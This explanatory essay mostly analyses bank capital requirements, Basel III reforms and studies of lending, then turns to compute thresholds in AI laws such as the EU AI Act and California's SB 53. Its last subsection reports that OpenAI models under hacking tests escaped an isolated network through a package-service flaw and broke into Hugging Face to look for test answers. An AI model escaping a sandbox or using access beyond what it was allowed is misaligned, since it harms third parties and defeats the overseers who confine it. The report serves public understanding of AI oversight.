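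The 35 per cent mortgage weight comes from Basel II, the previous agreement. In the final version of Basel III, the standard weight for most home loans runs from 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Supervisors let some banks estimate risk with their own models instead. The output floor limits how much capital this can save by requiring a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give 100 and the bank's models give 50, the bank must use 72.5.

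**United States.** In November 2025 US regulators relaxed the leverage rule for the largest banking groups. In April 2026 the leverage ratio required of the banks these groups own fell from 6 per cent to at most 4. The OCC wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop to the risk-based rules, not a limit that often binds. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025), the new leverage requirement is below the risk-based one for all the largest groups and most of the banks they own.

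Under the formula, one such bank with capital of 10, a capital requirement of 10 per cent and an average risk weight of 50 per cent could hold assets of 167 under the old leverage rule. The new rule would allow 250, but the capital requirement would limit it to 200. The groups as a whole gained much less room. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports an official estimate that their required capital fell by 13 billion dollars, or less than 2 per cent.

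Banks seem to have used the extra room to hold more Treasury securities. Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said in October 2026 that they were doing so (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). If she is right, the old rule had been limiting their Treasury holdings. But Bowman supported the change, and banks may buy government bonds for many other reasons.

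In March 2026 the US agencies proposed changes to the risk weights and other capital rules, which the Federal Reserve summarises in *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). For all but the largest banks, the weight on corporate loans would fall from 100 to 95 per cent, so capital of 10 would support about 105 in corporate loans instead of 100. Weights on certain mortgages would depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The largest banks would calculate one set of risk-based ratios instead of two, and their surcharge would move in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so that a little growth would no longer cause a large increase. The agencies expect total capital in the banking system to fall modestly (*Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026).

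These were still proposals at the start of December, when Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve should finalise them by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). Large US banks also have a buffer that depends on a stress test, which estimates their losses in a severe recession. The buffer can change sharply from one year to the next. The Federal Reserve has already finalised a related change, voting 6–1 in September to average the test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

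**European Union.** The EU applies the full Basel III standards to all its banks, not only the large international ones (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness of the banking sector*). It is phasing in the output floor until 2030, with longer temporary relief for some mortgages and for loans to unrated companies. The Commission is reconsidering the floor and the relief. According to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the relief permanent would reduce required capital by 2033 more than any other option under discussion.

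The Commission also wants to limit national regulators' power to demand extra capital on top of the EU rules (The Irish Times, *Irish lenders to gain little from key part of EU banking competitiveness plan*, July 2026). The European Central Bank has recommended merging the various buffers into two, one of which authorities could release in bad times (Agence Europe, *European Commission postpones presentation of proposals for simplifying banking prudential rules*, 2025). None of this is law yet, but Berrigan (2026), who heads the Commission's financial services department, promises legislative proposals in the first quarter of 2027.

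### Models in which capital limits money creation

Graziani's work on the monetary circuit doesn't contain a capital multiplier, but a more recent model in the same tradition does. Li (2022), in *The macroeconomic effects of Basel III regulations*, describes an economy of households, firms and banks in which loans create deposits and banks need no reserves. Bank loans $L$ equal deposits plus capital, so deposits are $L - K$. If borrowers pay the interest rate $r_L$ and depositors receive $r_D$, the bank's yearly profit, all of which it keeps, is

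$$\Delta K = r_L L - r_D (L - K) = (r_L - r_D)L + r_D K.$$

Li then assumes that banks lend as much as the rule allows, so that $L = K/(kw)$. Dividing by $K$ gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of lending:

$$g = r_D + \frac{r_L - r_D}{k\,w}.$$

For example, suppose the deposit rate is 2 per cent and the lending rate is 0.3 percentage points higher. This margin is low because it represents what remains after running costs and defaults, which Li leaves out. With a capital requirement of 10 per cent and a risk weight of 100 per cent, lending grows by 5 per cent a year. Raising the requirement to 12 per cent lowers growth to 4.5 per cent. Keeping it at 10 per cent but halving the margin lowers growth to 3.5 per cent, as would doubling the requirement with the original margin. Lending growth here depends on profitability and the capital rule together, which fits the fuller version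 of the banking claim better than the slogan.

Li also finds that stricter capital rules make banks safer but leave firms deeper in debt, and so more fragile. The ratio of firms' debt to their physical capital is $\beta_0/g$, where $\beta_0$ is the rate at which they want to invest with borrowed money and $g$ is the growth rate. If $\beta_0$ is 3 per cent, the ratio rises from 60 to 67 per cent when growth falls from 5 to 4.5 per cent. This result depends on firms wanting to borrow at the same pace in a slower economy, which seems doubtful.

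The bigger problem is that Li assumes capital limits lending. Banks in the model always lend up to the limit, and they can't issue shares. The model is useful for working out what follows if capital binds, but it gives no evidence that capital does bind.

*Money Creation and Destruction* (Faure and Gersbach, 2017) models an economy in which some firms can borrow directly from households by selling bonds, and others need bank loans. Banks create deposits when they lend, and the central bank lends them reserves at a set rate. If prices are fully flexible and all banks behave alike, the economy reaches the best possible outcome whatever the capital rule is.

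Capital rules start to matter when prices are rigid. At some central-bank rates, lending then either grows without limit or falls to zero, because a bank in this kind of model earns the same on each additional loan, so if one more loan is profitable, the next is too. The central bank can normally prevent both outcomes by choosing the right rate, but it may be unable to when that rate is below zero. A minimum capital ratio combined with a suitable rate can then keep money creation at an efficient level.

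Even this combination can't prevent a slump in lending unless economic conditions are good enough, because a capital rule can stop banks from lending too much but can't make lending worthwhile. Faure and Gersbach say that the all-or-nothing results come from the simplicity of the model, so the model is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

Why would a regulator have to impose the limit at all? Depositors lose money when a bank fails (unless they are insured), so they might be expected to restrain it. Gersbach and Zelzner (2022), in *Why Bank Money Creation?*, argue that they do so only if the bank needs their money before it can lend. In their model, checking on borrowers makes it more likely that loans succeed, but bankers gain something from not bothering. Let $\Delta$ be the increase in the probability of success, $b$ the banker's gain from shirking per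 unit lent, and $R_L$ and $R_D$ the repayments per unit on loans and deposits when loans succeed. The bank checks its borrowers if

$$\Delta\,[R_L L - R_D(L - K)] \ge bL, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{L}{K} \le \frac{\Delta R_D}{b - \Delta(R_L - R_D)}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. With $\Delta = 0.2$, $R_L = 1.10$, $R_D = 1.05$ and $b = 0.03$, the bank stays careful until its loans reach 10.5 times its capital. If $b$ is 0.05, it stops being careful at 5.25 times.

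Households that hand their savings to a bank would keep the bank below such a limit. But when the bank creates the deposit itself, households receive it as payment for something they sold to a firm and have no reason to think about how much the bank has lent, so a rule is needed. Gersbach and Zelzner find that the best uniform limit is loose enough to let some banks be careless, because a stricter one would hold back careful banks too much. A regulator who could judge each bank's risk perfectly could avoid that compromise with risk-based requirements, but real regulators have to rely partly on what banks tell them.

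### Other limits on lending

How much a bank lends depends on more than its capital, most obviously on whether it can find enough creditworthy borrowers. If it can't, it may respond to a looser capital rule by returning money to its owners. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) mentions share buybacks and dividends alongside lending as possible uses of the capital that the American proposals would free.

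Interest rates matter as well, and a change in the central bank's rate can easily have more effect than a change in the capital rule. Suppose a bank funds a corporate loan of 100 with 10 of capital and 90 of deposits. Shareholders expect a return of 12 per cent, depositors get 4 per cent, and running costs and expected defaults come to 1.5. To break even the bank has to charge

$$0.10 \times 12 + 0.90 \times 4 + 1.5 = 6.3 \text{ per cent}.$$

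Raising the capital requirement from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.08 percentage points to the break-even rate. The increase may be smaller, since shareholders may accept a lower return from a safer bank. If the central bank raises its rate by 2 points and deposit rates follow, the break-even rate rises by 1.8 points.

The same arithmetic shows how capital rules affect the mix of loans. A mortgage with a risk weight of 35 per cent needs only 3.5 of capital per 100 lent, so funding it costs 4.28 per cent, compared with 4.80 for the corporate loan. Even a bank with enough capital to make both loans therefore has a reason to charge the firm more.

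A further objection is that many banks hold more capital than the rules require. Common equity at EU banks averaged 15.8 per cent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Banking Authority sets out its priorities for strengthening competitiveness* (2026). The Basel minimum and conservation buffer together require 7 per cent. The real gap is smaller, because other buffers and supervisors' demands on individual banks use up part of it. The average also doesn't show how much spare capital the weakest banks have. Banks probably keep some of the remaining capital as a safety margin because of the rules. But if investors would insist on 15.8 per cent even without the rules, the requirement doesn't limit lending.

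Hu and Schabert (2026), in *Bank Regulation and Post-2008 US Monetary Policy*, reach a very different conclusion for the United States. They model an economy in which the capital requirement can switch between binding and not binding, and estimate from the data when it was binding. They find that it has been binding almost continuously since 2008, except at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when regulators temporarily relaxed it. This is the best support for the strong claim among the models here, but it is indirect. They infer the result from economy-wide data, not from how individual banks behaved near their limits, and their rule is a leverage ratio without risk weights. They also attribute the result more to low real interest rates, which made capital expensive relative to other funding, than to stricter regulation. The requirement's effect therefore depended on the price of capital,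 even if it was binding throughout.

The price of raising capital varies a great deal. A healthy bank that earns 12 per cent on its capital and keeps half of those earnings can expand its lending by 6 per cent a year without selling new shares. The capital requirement restricts it only if it wants to grow faster and investors won't provide the extra capital at an acceptable price. A bank that has just made large losses has no profit to retain, and issuing new shares may be extremely expensive just when it needs the capital.

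Capital requirements limit lending by some banks at some times, especially after losses. They affect the price and composition of lending much more widely. Measuring the size of these effects requires evidence from actual changes in the rules.

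## What happened to lending when capital requirements changed

When regulators raised capital requirements, the affected banks generally lent less to firms than similar banks did. Most estimates of the reduction are between 2 and 8 per cent for each extra percentage point of required capital. Capital requirements therefore pass the last of the four checks for a binding rule, at least in the places and years economists have studied. But the banks met the higher ratios mostly by cutting or rearranging their assets rather than by adding capital, and other lenders replaced part of the lost credit.

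### Separating the rule from the health of the bank

Suppose a supervisor raises a bank's capital requirement from 8 to 9 per cent, and the bank's lending falls by 5 per cent over the next year. The supervisor may have acted because the bank's loans were going bad, which would probably have led the bank to cut lending anyway. Its customers may also have been in trouble and wanted to borrow less. Comparing lending before and after the change would attribute the whole fall to the higher requirement.

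Economists separate changes in firms' demand for credit from changes in banks' willingness to lend by studying firms that borrow from several banks at once. If a firm's sales collapse, it wants less credit from all its banks, so a difference between the banks' cuts probably comes from the banks. That difference could still reflect each bank's health rather than its capital requirement. To address this, economists can study a requirement that changed for reasons unrelated to the bank's loans, or compare different loans by the same bank.

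*The Real Effects of Bank Capital Requirements* (Fraisse, Lé and Thesmar, 2020) compares loans from different banks to the same firm, and loans from the same bank to different firms. Capital requirements could differ across these loans because Basel II let banks estimate risk with their own models. The invented figures below show how these comparisons help.

| | Bank A lends | Bank B lends | Gap between A and B |
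|---|---|---|---|
| Safe firm | 90 (6% capital required) | 100 (6% required) | 10% |
| Risky firm | 68 (8% required) | 80 (6% required) | 15% |

Bank A lends the safe firm 10 per cent less than Bank B does, although both face the same requirement on that loan. This gap reflects A's general weakness or caution. If that were the only difference between the banks, A would lend the risky firm 72, which is 10 per cent less than B's 80. It actually lends 68, or 5.6 per cent less than 72. A's requirement on the risky loan is 2 percentage points higher than B's, so each extra point reduces lending by about 2.8 per cent.

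A regression does the same for thousands of firms and banks. In simplified form, if $L_{fbt}$ is what bank $b$ lends to firm $f$ in year $t$ and $k_{fbt}$ is the capital requirement on that loan,

$$\ln L_{fbt} = \beta\,k_{fbt} + a_{ft} + c_{bt} + \varepsilon_{fbt}.$$

The term $a_{ft}$ absorbs whatever affects the firm that year, such as falling sales, and $c_{bt}$ absorbs whatever affects all of the bank's lending. That leaves $\beta$, the effect of the requirement, plus an error term.

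### How much lending fell

The French banking supervisor asked the six largest banking groups, which made about 80 per cent of the country's corporate loans, for details of their loans to firms from 2008 to 2011. From these data, Fraisse and colleagues find that raising capital requirements by one percentage point reduces lending by 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. Firms could borrow only a limited amount more from their other banks. Firms whose average requirement rose by one percentage point had 1.1 per cent less in fixed assets, 0.8 per cent fewer employees and 2.7 per cent lower capital expenditure.

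These are the published figures. A 2017 working paper by Fraisse, Lé and Thesmar, with the same title, put the fall in lending at 10 per cent. In that version, the effect was only about 1 per cent for firms that kept borrowing from the same bank, and most of the total came from banks starting or ending relationships with firms. To measure that part, the economists had to decide which banks might have lent to a firm but didn't, and they counted any bank that had lent to the firm at some point in the period. Such choices can greatly affect the result, and the large revision is a reason to treat any single estimate with care.

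A more basic worry is that a bank whose model gives a firm a high capital requirement may lend it less simply because the bank thinks the firm is riskier than other banks do. In another draft, Fraisse and colleagues concede that they can't fully reject this explanation. But they can control for lasting differences in how banks view a firm, so only disagreements that change over time could explain the results. They also find similar effects on loans whose risk weights came from the standard rules, which banks didn't control.

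From 1998 to 2007, Britain's bank regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, averaging 10.8 per cent and ranging from 8 to 23. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used confidential data on 104 of these banks and identified 132 changes in their requirements. The regulator based these requirements mostly on how a bank organised itself and reported its figures, not on the quality of its loans. Neither past nor future loan losses predicted the changes, which makes it less likely that the regulator was singling out banks already about to shrink.

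Aiyar and colleagues could not compare loans to the same borrower, so they estimated loan demand from employment growth in 14 sectors, weighted by how much each bank lent to each sector. This is a cruder control, since a bank may have unusually weak customers within a healthy sector. They found that raising a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point lowered the growth of its lending to non-financial firms by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over the quarter of the change and the next three.

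If a bank at the average minimum of 10.8 per cent had to meet 11.8 per cent with the same capital, it would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by 8.5 per cent. The estimated fall in lending is not far below that. It is larger than the French estimate, perhaps because when only one bank faces a higher requirement, it loses business to its competitors.

In its 2011 capital exercise, the European Banking Authority told some of Europe's banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9 per cent by the end of June 2012. It chose the largest banks in each country until they covered half of that country's banking sector. A bank included in a small country could therefore be the same size as one left out in a big country. *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk 2018) summarises Mosk's study with Reint Gropp, Steven Ongena and Carlo Wix, which compares the included banks with the excluded ones.

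The chosen banks raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison banks did. They also cut their supply of syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, by 17 percentage points relative to the comparison banks. For this estimate, the economists could control for loan demand by looking at firms with several lenders. The assets of firms that had relied heavily on the chosen banks grew 4 percentage points less than those of other firms, their investment grew 6 points less, and their sales grew 5 points less. Unlisted firms accounted for this slower growth, probably because they find it harder to replace a bank loan.

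The fall in syndicated lending is too large to apply to bank lending in general. The banks had only months to comply, during a debt crisis, and syndicated loans are only part of their business.

**Slovenia.** Sivec and Volk (2017), in *Bank Response to Policy Related Changes in Capital Requirements*, collected the notices that Slovenian banks received about their requirements between 2009 and 2015 and calculated how far each bank would fall short of its new requirement. For every extra percentage point of shortfall, loans to the same firm grew 3.54 percentage points less. This is closer to the French estimate than to the British one, although a shortfall differs from a requirement, since a bank with plenty of capital can receive the same notice and have no shortfall.

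**Spain.** Banks normally deduct an amount from their profits, called a provision, when they expect loans to go bad. From 2000, Spain required them to deduct extra in good years and let them draw on this buffer in bad ones, a rule known as dynamic provisioning. The rule affected some banks more than others, and Spain revised it several times, which gave economists several changes to study. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, find that an additional percentage point of buffer led banks to provide firms with 9 percentage points more credit in the crisis.

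This is consistent with the other results. A higher requirement leaves a bank less room to lend, while the Spanish buffer was money banks had already saved and could now use. Both results suggest that capital was scarce. They also suggest that the timing of a requirement may matter as much as its average level, because building up the same capital costs a bank much less in a boom than after heavy losses.

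### More capital or smaller risk-weighted assets

The EBA's banks increased their capital by 19 per cent over the period of the study, but so did banks that faced no new requirement, so the increase can't be attributed to the rule. The two groups differed only in how much they reduced their risk-weighted assets. Aiyar and colleagues likewise find no significant link between changes in a British bank's capital requirement and changes in its capital.

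One reason is that new shares partly benefit the bank's existing lenders. If the bank is weak, some of the new shareholders' money makes its existing debts safer, so the bank has to sell the shares cheaply. Economists call this debt overhang. Consistent with this, Mosk reports that the EBA's banks were more likely to shrink if they had a lot of subordinated debt, which a failing bank repays only after its other debts.

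The distinction matters for safety. The next table shows five ways a bank can raise its reported capital ratio from 9 to 10 per cent. The bank starts with capital of 9 and corporate loans of 100, which have a risk weight of 100 per cent. Mortgages have a risk weight of 35 per cent.

| What the bank does | Capital that can absorb losses | Corporate loans | Mortgages | Loss-absorbing capital per 100 of loans |
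|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9 | 100 | 0 | 9 |
| Sells 1 of new shares | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Cuts its lending by 10 | 9 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Moves 15.4 from corporate loans into mortgages | 9 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 9 |
| Gets a lower average weight of 90% from its own risk model | 9 | 100 | 0 | 9 |
| Stops deducting 1 of doubtful assets when it reports its capital | 9 | 100 | 0 | 9 |

Only the new shares increase the amount the bank can lose before it fails. Cutting lending makes the bank equally safe per unit of loans, but firms lose 10 of credit. Moving into mortgages makes the bank safer if mortgages are about a third as risky as corporate loans. The last two changes may have no effect on safety.

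Juelsrud and Getz Wold, in *Risk-weighted capital requirements and portfolio rebalancing*, study a 2013 reform that raised capital requirements in Norway. Banks increased their capital ratios by reducing risk-weighted assets, mostly by lowering the average risk weight. Credit to companies fell substantially compared with credit to households, and this hurt employment growth at small firms. Banks also raised their interest rates, which suggests that they had reduced the supply of credit, since weaker demand from companies would more likely have lowered rates.

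Banks that move towards assets with lower risk weights don't necessarily become safer, though a regulator might welcome the move. A banking system with more and more of its money in housing is exposed to a fall in house prices, even if household loans carry low weights. Weights can also fall because a bank has changed its risk model rather than its loans.

The banks in the EBA's exercise also used accounting to raise their capital ratios. Regulators require banks to deduct certain items from their capital before calculating the ratio. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues find in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that the banks substantially increased their reported capital by reducing these deductions, without a matching increase in their book equity. Bostandzic, Irresberger and colleagues find that regulatory measures of the banks' solvency improved after the exercise, while measures based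 on market prices got worse. Share prices partly reflect expected profits, so the market measures don't prove that the banks had become more likely to fail. But the higher reported ratios are poor evidence that they had become safer.

Mosk proposes that regulators specify an amount of new capital rather than a ratio, as the United States did after its 2009 stress test. If a bank has to raise $1 of new capital, it can't satisfy the regulator by cutting $10 of loans instead. The drawback is that the regulator has to work out a suitable amount for each bank and revise it as the bank grows, whereas the capital required by a ratio adjusts automatically.

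More recent work is more optimistic about banks' ability to raise capital. *The Short-Run Endogeneity of Bank Capital* (Schmitz, Foos and colleagues, 2025) summarises research for the Basel Committee on banks around the world. It concludes that managers adjust capital even in the short run when requirements change or a bank gets into difficulty, and that studies which treat capital as fixed underestimate this. The finding corrects a reading of the formula $K/(kw)$ that holds $K$ constant. It is weaker evidence against the EBA results, which don't assume fixed capital. The simplest way to reconcile the two is that banks can raise capital fairly quickly when their shares sell at a decent price, and that many European banks couldn't get a decent price in 2011.

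### Lenders outside the rule

Foreign banks can operate in Britain through subsidiaries, which are separate British companies, or through branches, which are part of the foreign bank. British capital requirements applied to the subsidiaries but not to the branches. The branches followed their home countries' rules, which typically set a minimum of 8 per cent. Aiyar and colleagues therefore looked at whether 173 foreign branches lent more when competing banks faced higher British requirements.

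They did. For every 1 per cent that the regulated banks cut their lending because of a higher requirement, the branches increased theirs by about 3 per cent. The average branch lent only about a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank, but there were more branches, so the share of lost lending that they replaced was roughly

$$3 \times \frac{1}{15} \times \frac{173}{104} \approx \frac{1}{3}.$$

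For every 100 that the regulated banks cut from their lending, the branches lent about 33 more, so lending to firms fell by about 67. The true leak was probably larger, since this estimate leaves out lending from abroad and borrowing on bond markets. Aiyar and colleagues also report early results suggesting that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from one to the other, in which case the borrowers may hardly have noticed. In Spain, Jiménez and colleagues likewise find that banks exempt from the provisioning rule, or less affected by it, took advantage of the difference.

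Norway has had a more visible version of the same problem. According to the law firm Schjødt's *The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's response to the wave of emigration*, two small specialist banks have moved abroad, two more have announced plans to leave, and Swedish banks have bought another two. Norway adds a systemic risk buffer of 4.5 per cent to its banks' capital requirements, while Sweden has no general equivalent. A Swedish bank can lend to Norwegians through a branch.

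Other countries can agree to apply the Norwegian buffer to their own banks' loans in Norway, and in 2023 the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body, recommended that they do so. But the recommendation covered only banks with more than 5 billion kroner of risk-weighted exposures there, and small specialist banks can fall below that threshold. The Norwegian ministry responds that the buffer should apply to all loans in Norway. A requirement based on the borrower's location is harder for banks to avoid than one based on their own. Basel III already requires foreign banks to apply a country's countercyclical buffer to their loans there.

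Private credit funds are a newer route around the rules. They lend money from pension funds, insurers and other investors directly to companies, and no bank capital requirement applies to them. They were much smaller when the British data end in 2007, so the leak today could be well above a third. Their growth doesn't show how large the leak is, because many investors sought higher returns when interest rates were low in the 2010s, and the funds would probably have grown even without stricter capital rules.

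Banks are still partly in this business, because they lend to the funds. Suppose a fund makes 100 of corporate loans with 50 from its investors and 50 from a bank. The investors take the first losses, so the bank's loan might have a risk weight of only 20 per cent. At a capital requirement of 10 per cent, the bank needs 1 of capital, compared with 10 if it had made all the loans itself.

The fund's investors would bear the first 50 of losses on the corporate loans. If they can't suddenly withdraw their money, the system may be safer than when the bank made the loans itself, even though the arrangement looks like avoidance. That is less likely if the investors borrowed their 50 from other banks.

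### Total credit, the long run and slack rules

A comparison between banks doesn't directly measure how total credit changed. Suppose a firm borrows 100 from each of two banks. One bank's requirement rises, so it cuts its loan to 95, and the other takes some of the business by raising its loan to 103. The two loans now differ by 8, but the firm's total borrowing has fallen by only 2. If both banks' requirements had risen, the second bank might not have lent more, and the firm's borrowing might have fallen by 10. So neither the 8 nor the 2 reliably predicts the effect of a rule that applies to every bank.

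The studies also follow lending for a few quarters or years. Over a longer period, a bank can retain enough extra profit to meet the higher requirement and lend as much as it would have under the old rule, though at a slightly higher cost. If it pays shareholders as much as before and issues no new shares, its lending may stay below that level permanently.

Comparing economy-wide forecasts with what happened gives some reason to expect small long-run effects. In 2010 the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, predicted that Basel III would severely damage the economy, while an official group expected much less harm. Four years later, Money and Banking's *Higher capital requirements didn't slow the economy* (2014) firmly supported the official group's view. Growth depends on too many other things for this comparison to rule out modest harm, but damage as severe as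 the industry predicted would have been easy to see.

Finally, the estimates come mostly from times and places where the rule was binding. In the model that Fraisse and colleagues use to explain their results, a bank chooses its loans by weighing expected returns against risk. If it has more capital than those loans require, the risk weights don't affect its choice. French data from 2008 to 2011, when many banks were short of capital, can't show how a well-capitalised bank would respond in a calm year.

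It is hard to tell from banks' spare capital which of them are in that position. British banks that kept larger than usual margins above the minimum cut their lending by about 12 percentage points for each point added to the requirement, compared with 7.6 for the rest, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Aiyar and colleagues suggest that banks which find it hard to raise capital keep a large margin for that reason, and want to restore it when the minimum goes up.

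Some banks hold capital that they would keep whatever the regulator required. Aiyar and colleagues cite research on American credit card banks in the 1990s, whose investors seem to have insisted on much more capital than the rules required. Multiplying a rise in such a bank's minimum by any of the estimates above would give the wrong figure for the change in its lending.

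## Compute thresholds in law, and the models they miss

The compute thresholds in the AI laws in force in Europe and the United States only decide which developers have to test their models, report incidents or publish safety plans. None of these laws limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model, so it makes more sense to criticise the thresholds for missing models that deserve scrutiny than for failing to hold AI back. The evidence that they miss such models became much stronger in December 2026, when Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below the American threshold.

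### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Training compute | Further test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | None | Tell the government about training plans and the results of safety tests |
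| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | All developers above the threshold: publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents. Large ones: also publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

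In the EU, a model that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of serious harm on a large scale. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be equally capable. The Commission can therefore correct for models that the threshold misclassifies. The American laws rely more on the compute threshold itself.

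The revoked US order had a second reporting threshold, of 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The drafters set it at a thousandth of the usual threshold because they considered such models more dangerous for their size, so it worked like a crude risk weight.

The legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes included raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the compute threshold. Under the law, a company writes its own safety framework, and the state checks whether the company follows it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, presents this as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, since the companies have much of the expertise and regulators don't yet know which practices work.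 Illinois has passed a similar law, which will also require audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The European and Californian rules both count training done after a model's first long training run, but neither counts inference compute. The Californian definition also counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, although a chip can perform low-precision operations at least twice as fast as high-precision ones. Two developers could therefore rent the same chips for the same time and report very different totals.

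### The case for a cheap first filter

A developer can work out training compute before it trains anything. For most language models, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that the model uses for each piece of text, and $D$ is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, in its training data. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer has to choose both numbers in advance, and a regulator can check the answer against records of chip use.

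Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler rely on these practical advantages in their 2024 paper on training compute thresholds. They argue that compute also correlates with capability, so it can identify models worth examining before they harm anyone. They think this closer examination, rather than compute alone, should determine what precautions a developer takes. Matteo Pistillo, Heim and their co-authors likewise defend thresholds as an initial filter that regulators should combine with other measures.

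A compute threshold that only triggers an examination should miss very few dangerous models, even if it also catches many harmless ones. Suppose it costs $1 million to examine a model properly, and a dangerous model that nobody examined would do $10 billion of damage. Examining a model is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing that damage. If crossing the threshold instead led straight to duties costing $100 million, those duties would need more than a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the damage, and a much higher threshold would make sense. The right number of FLOP therefore depends partly on how much the first step should cost.

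### The case against

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability is too unstable for a fixed threshold to be useful. Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier because developers use better data and training methods. Techniques applied after the main training run can also improve a model with little extra compute. Hooker preferred thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

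DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides a good example. It reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, for a model that competed with the best of its time. An October 2025 analysis of SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models would escape the law, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or trick into breaking their rules than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

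According to the same analysis, only a few models were thought to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but other major developers would probably cross that threshold soon. In a note that Willison (2025) quoted that March, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

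On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many used considerably less. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to accelerate as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

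McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that he clarified that the totals include the later stages of training, so they are comparable with SB 53's definition. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several of the Opus models were below the threshold and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above it. If so, the threshold still covers the most capable Claude models. But these are guesses, and most developers keep their training compute secret.

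Anthropic is an interested party, and nobody outside the company can check its statement. The statement is still strong evidence because it was awkward for Anthropic to admit. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it hurt Anthropic competitively, and it undermines a threshold the company had supported when SB 53 was a bill. It also shows that a regulator can't rely on outside estimates to tell which models a law covers.

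Pretraining loss could catch some of what compute misses. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a better algorithm lowers it even if the compute stays the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on this loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in response but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to write code or break into computers. Loss also leaves out everything that happens after training.

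### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to an isolated network whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

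OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency office, which receives such reports, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Snow may not have meant the compute threshold, but McCandlish, according to IT之家, said that reliance on 10²⁶ FLOP had left the incident outside the rules.

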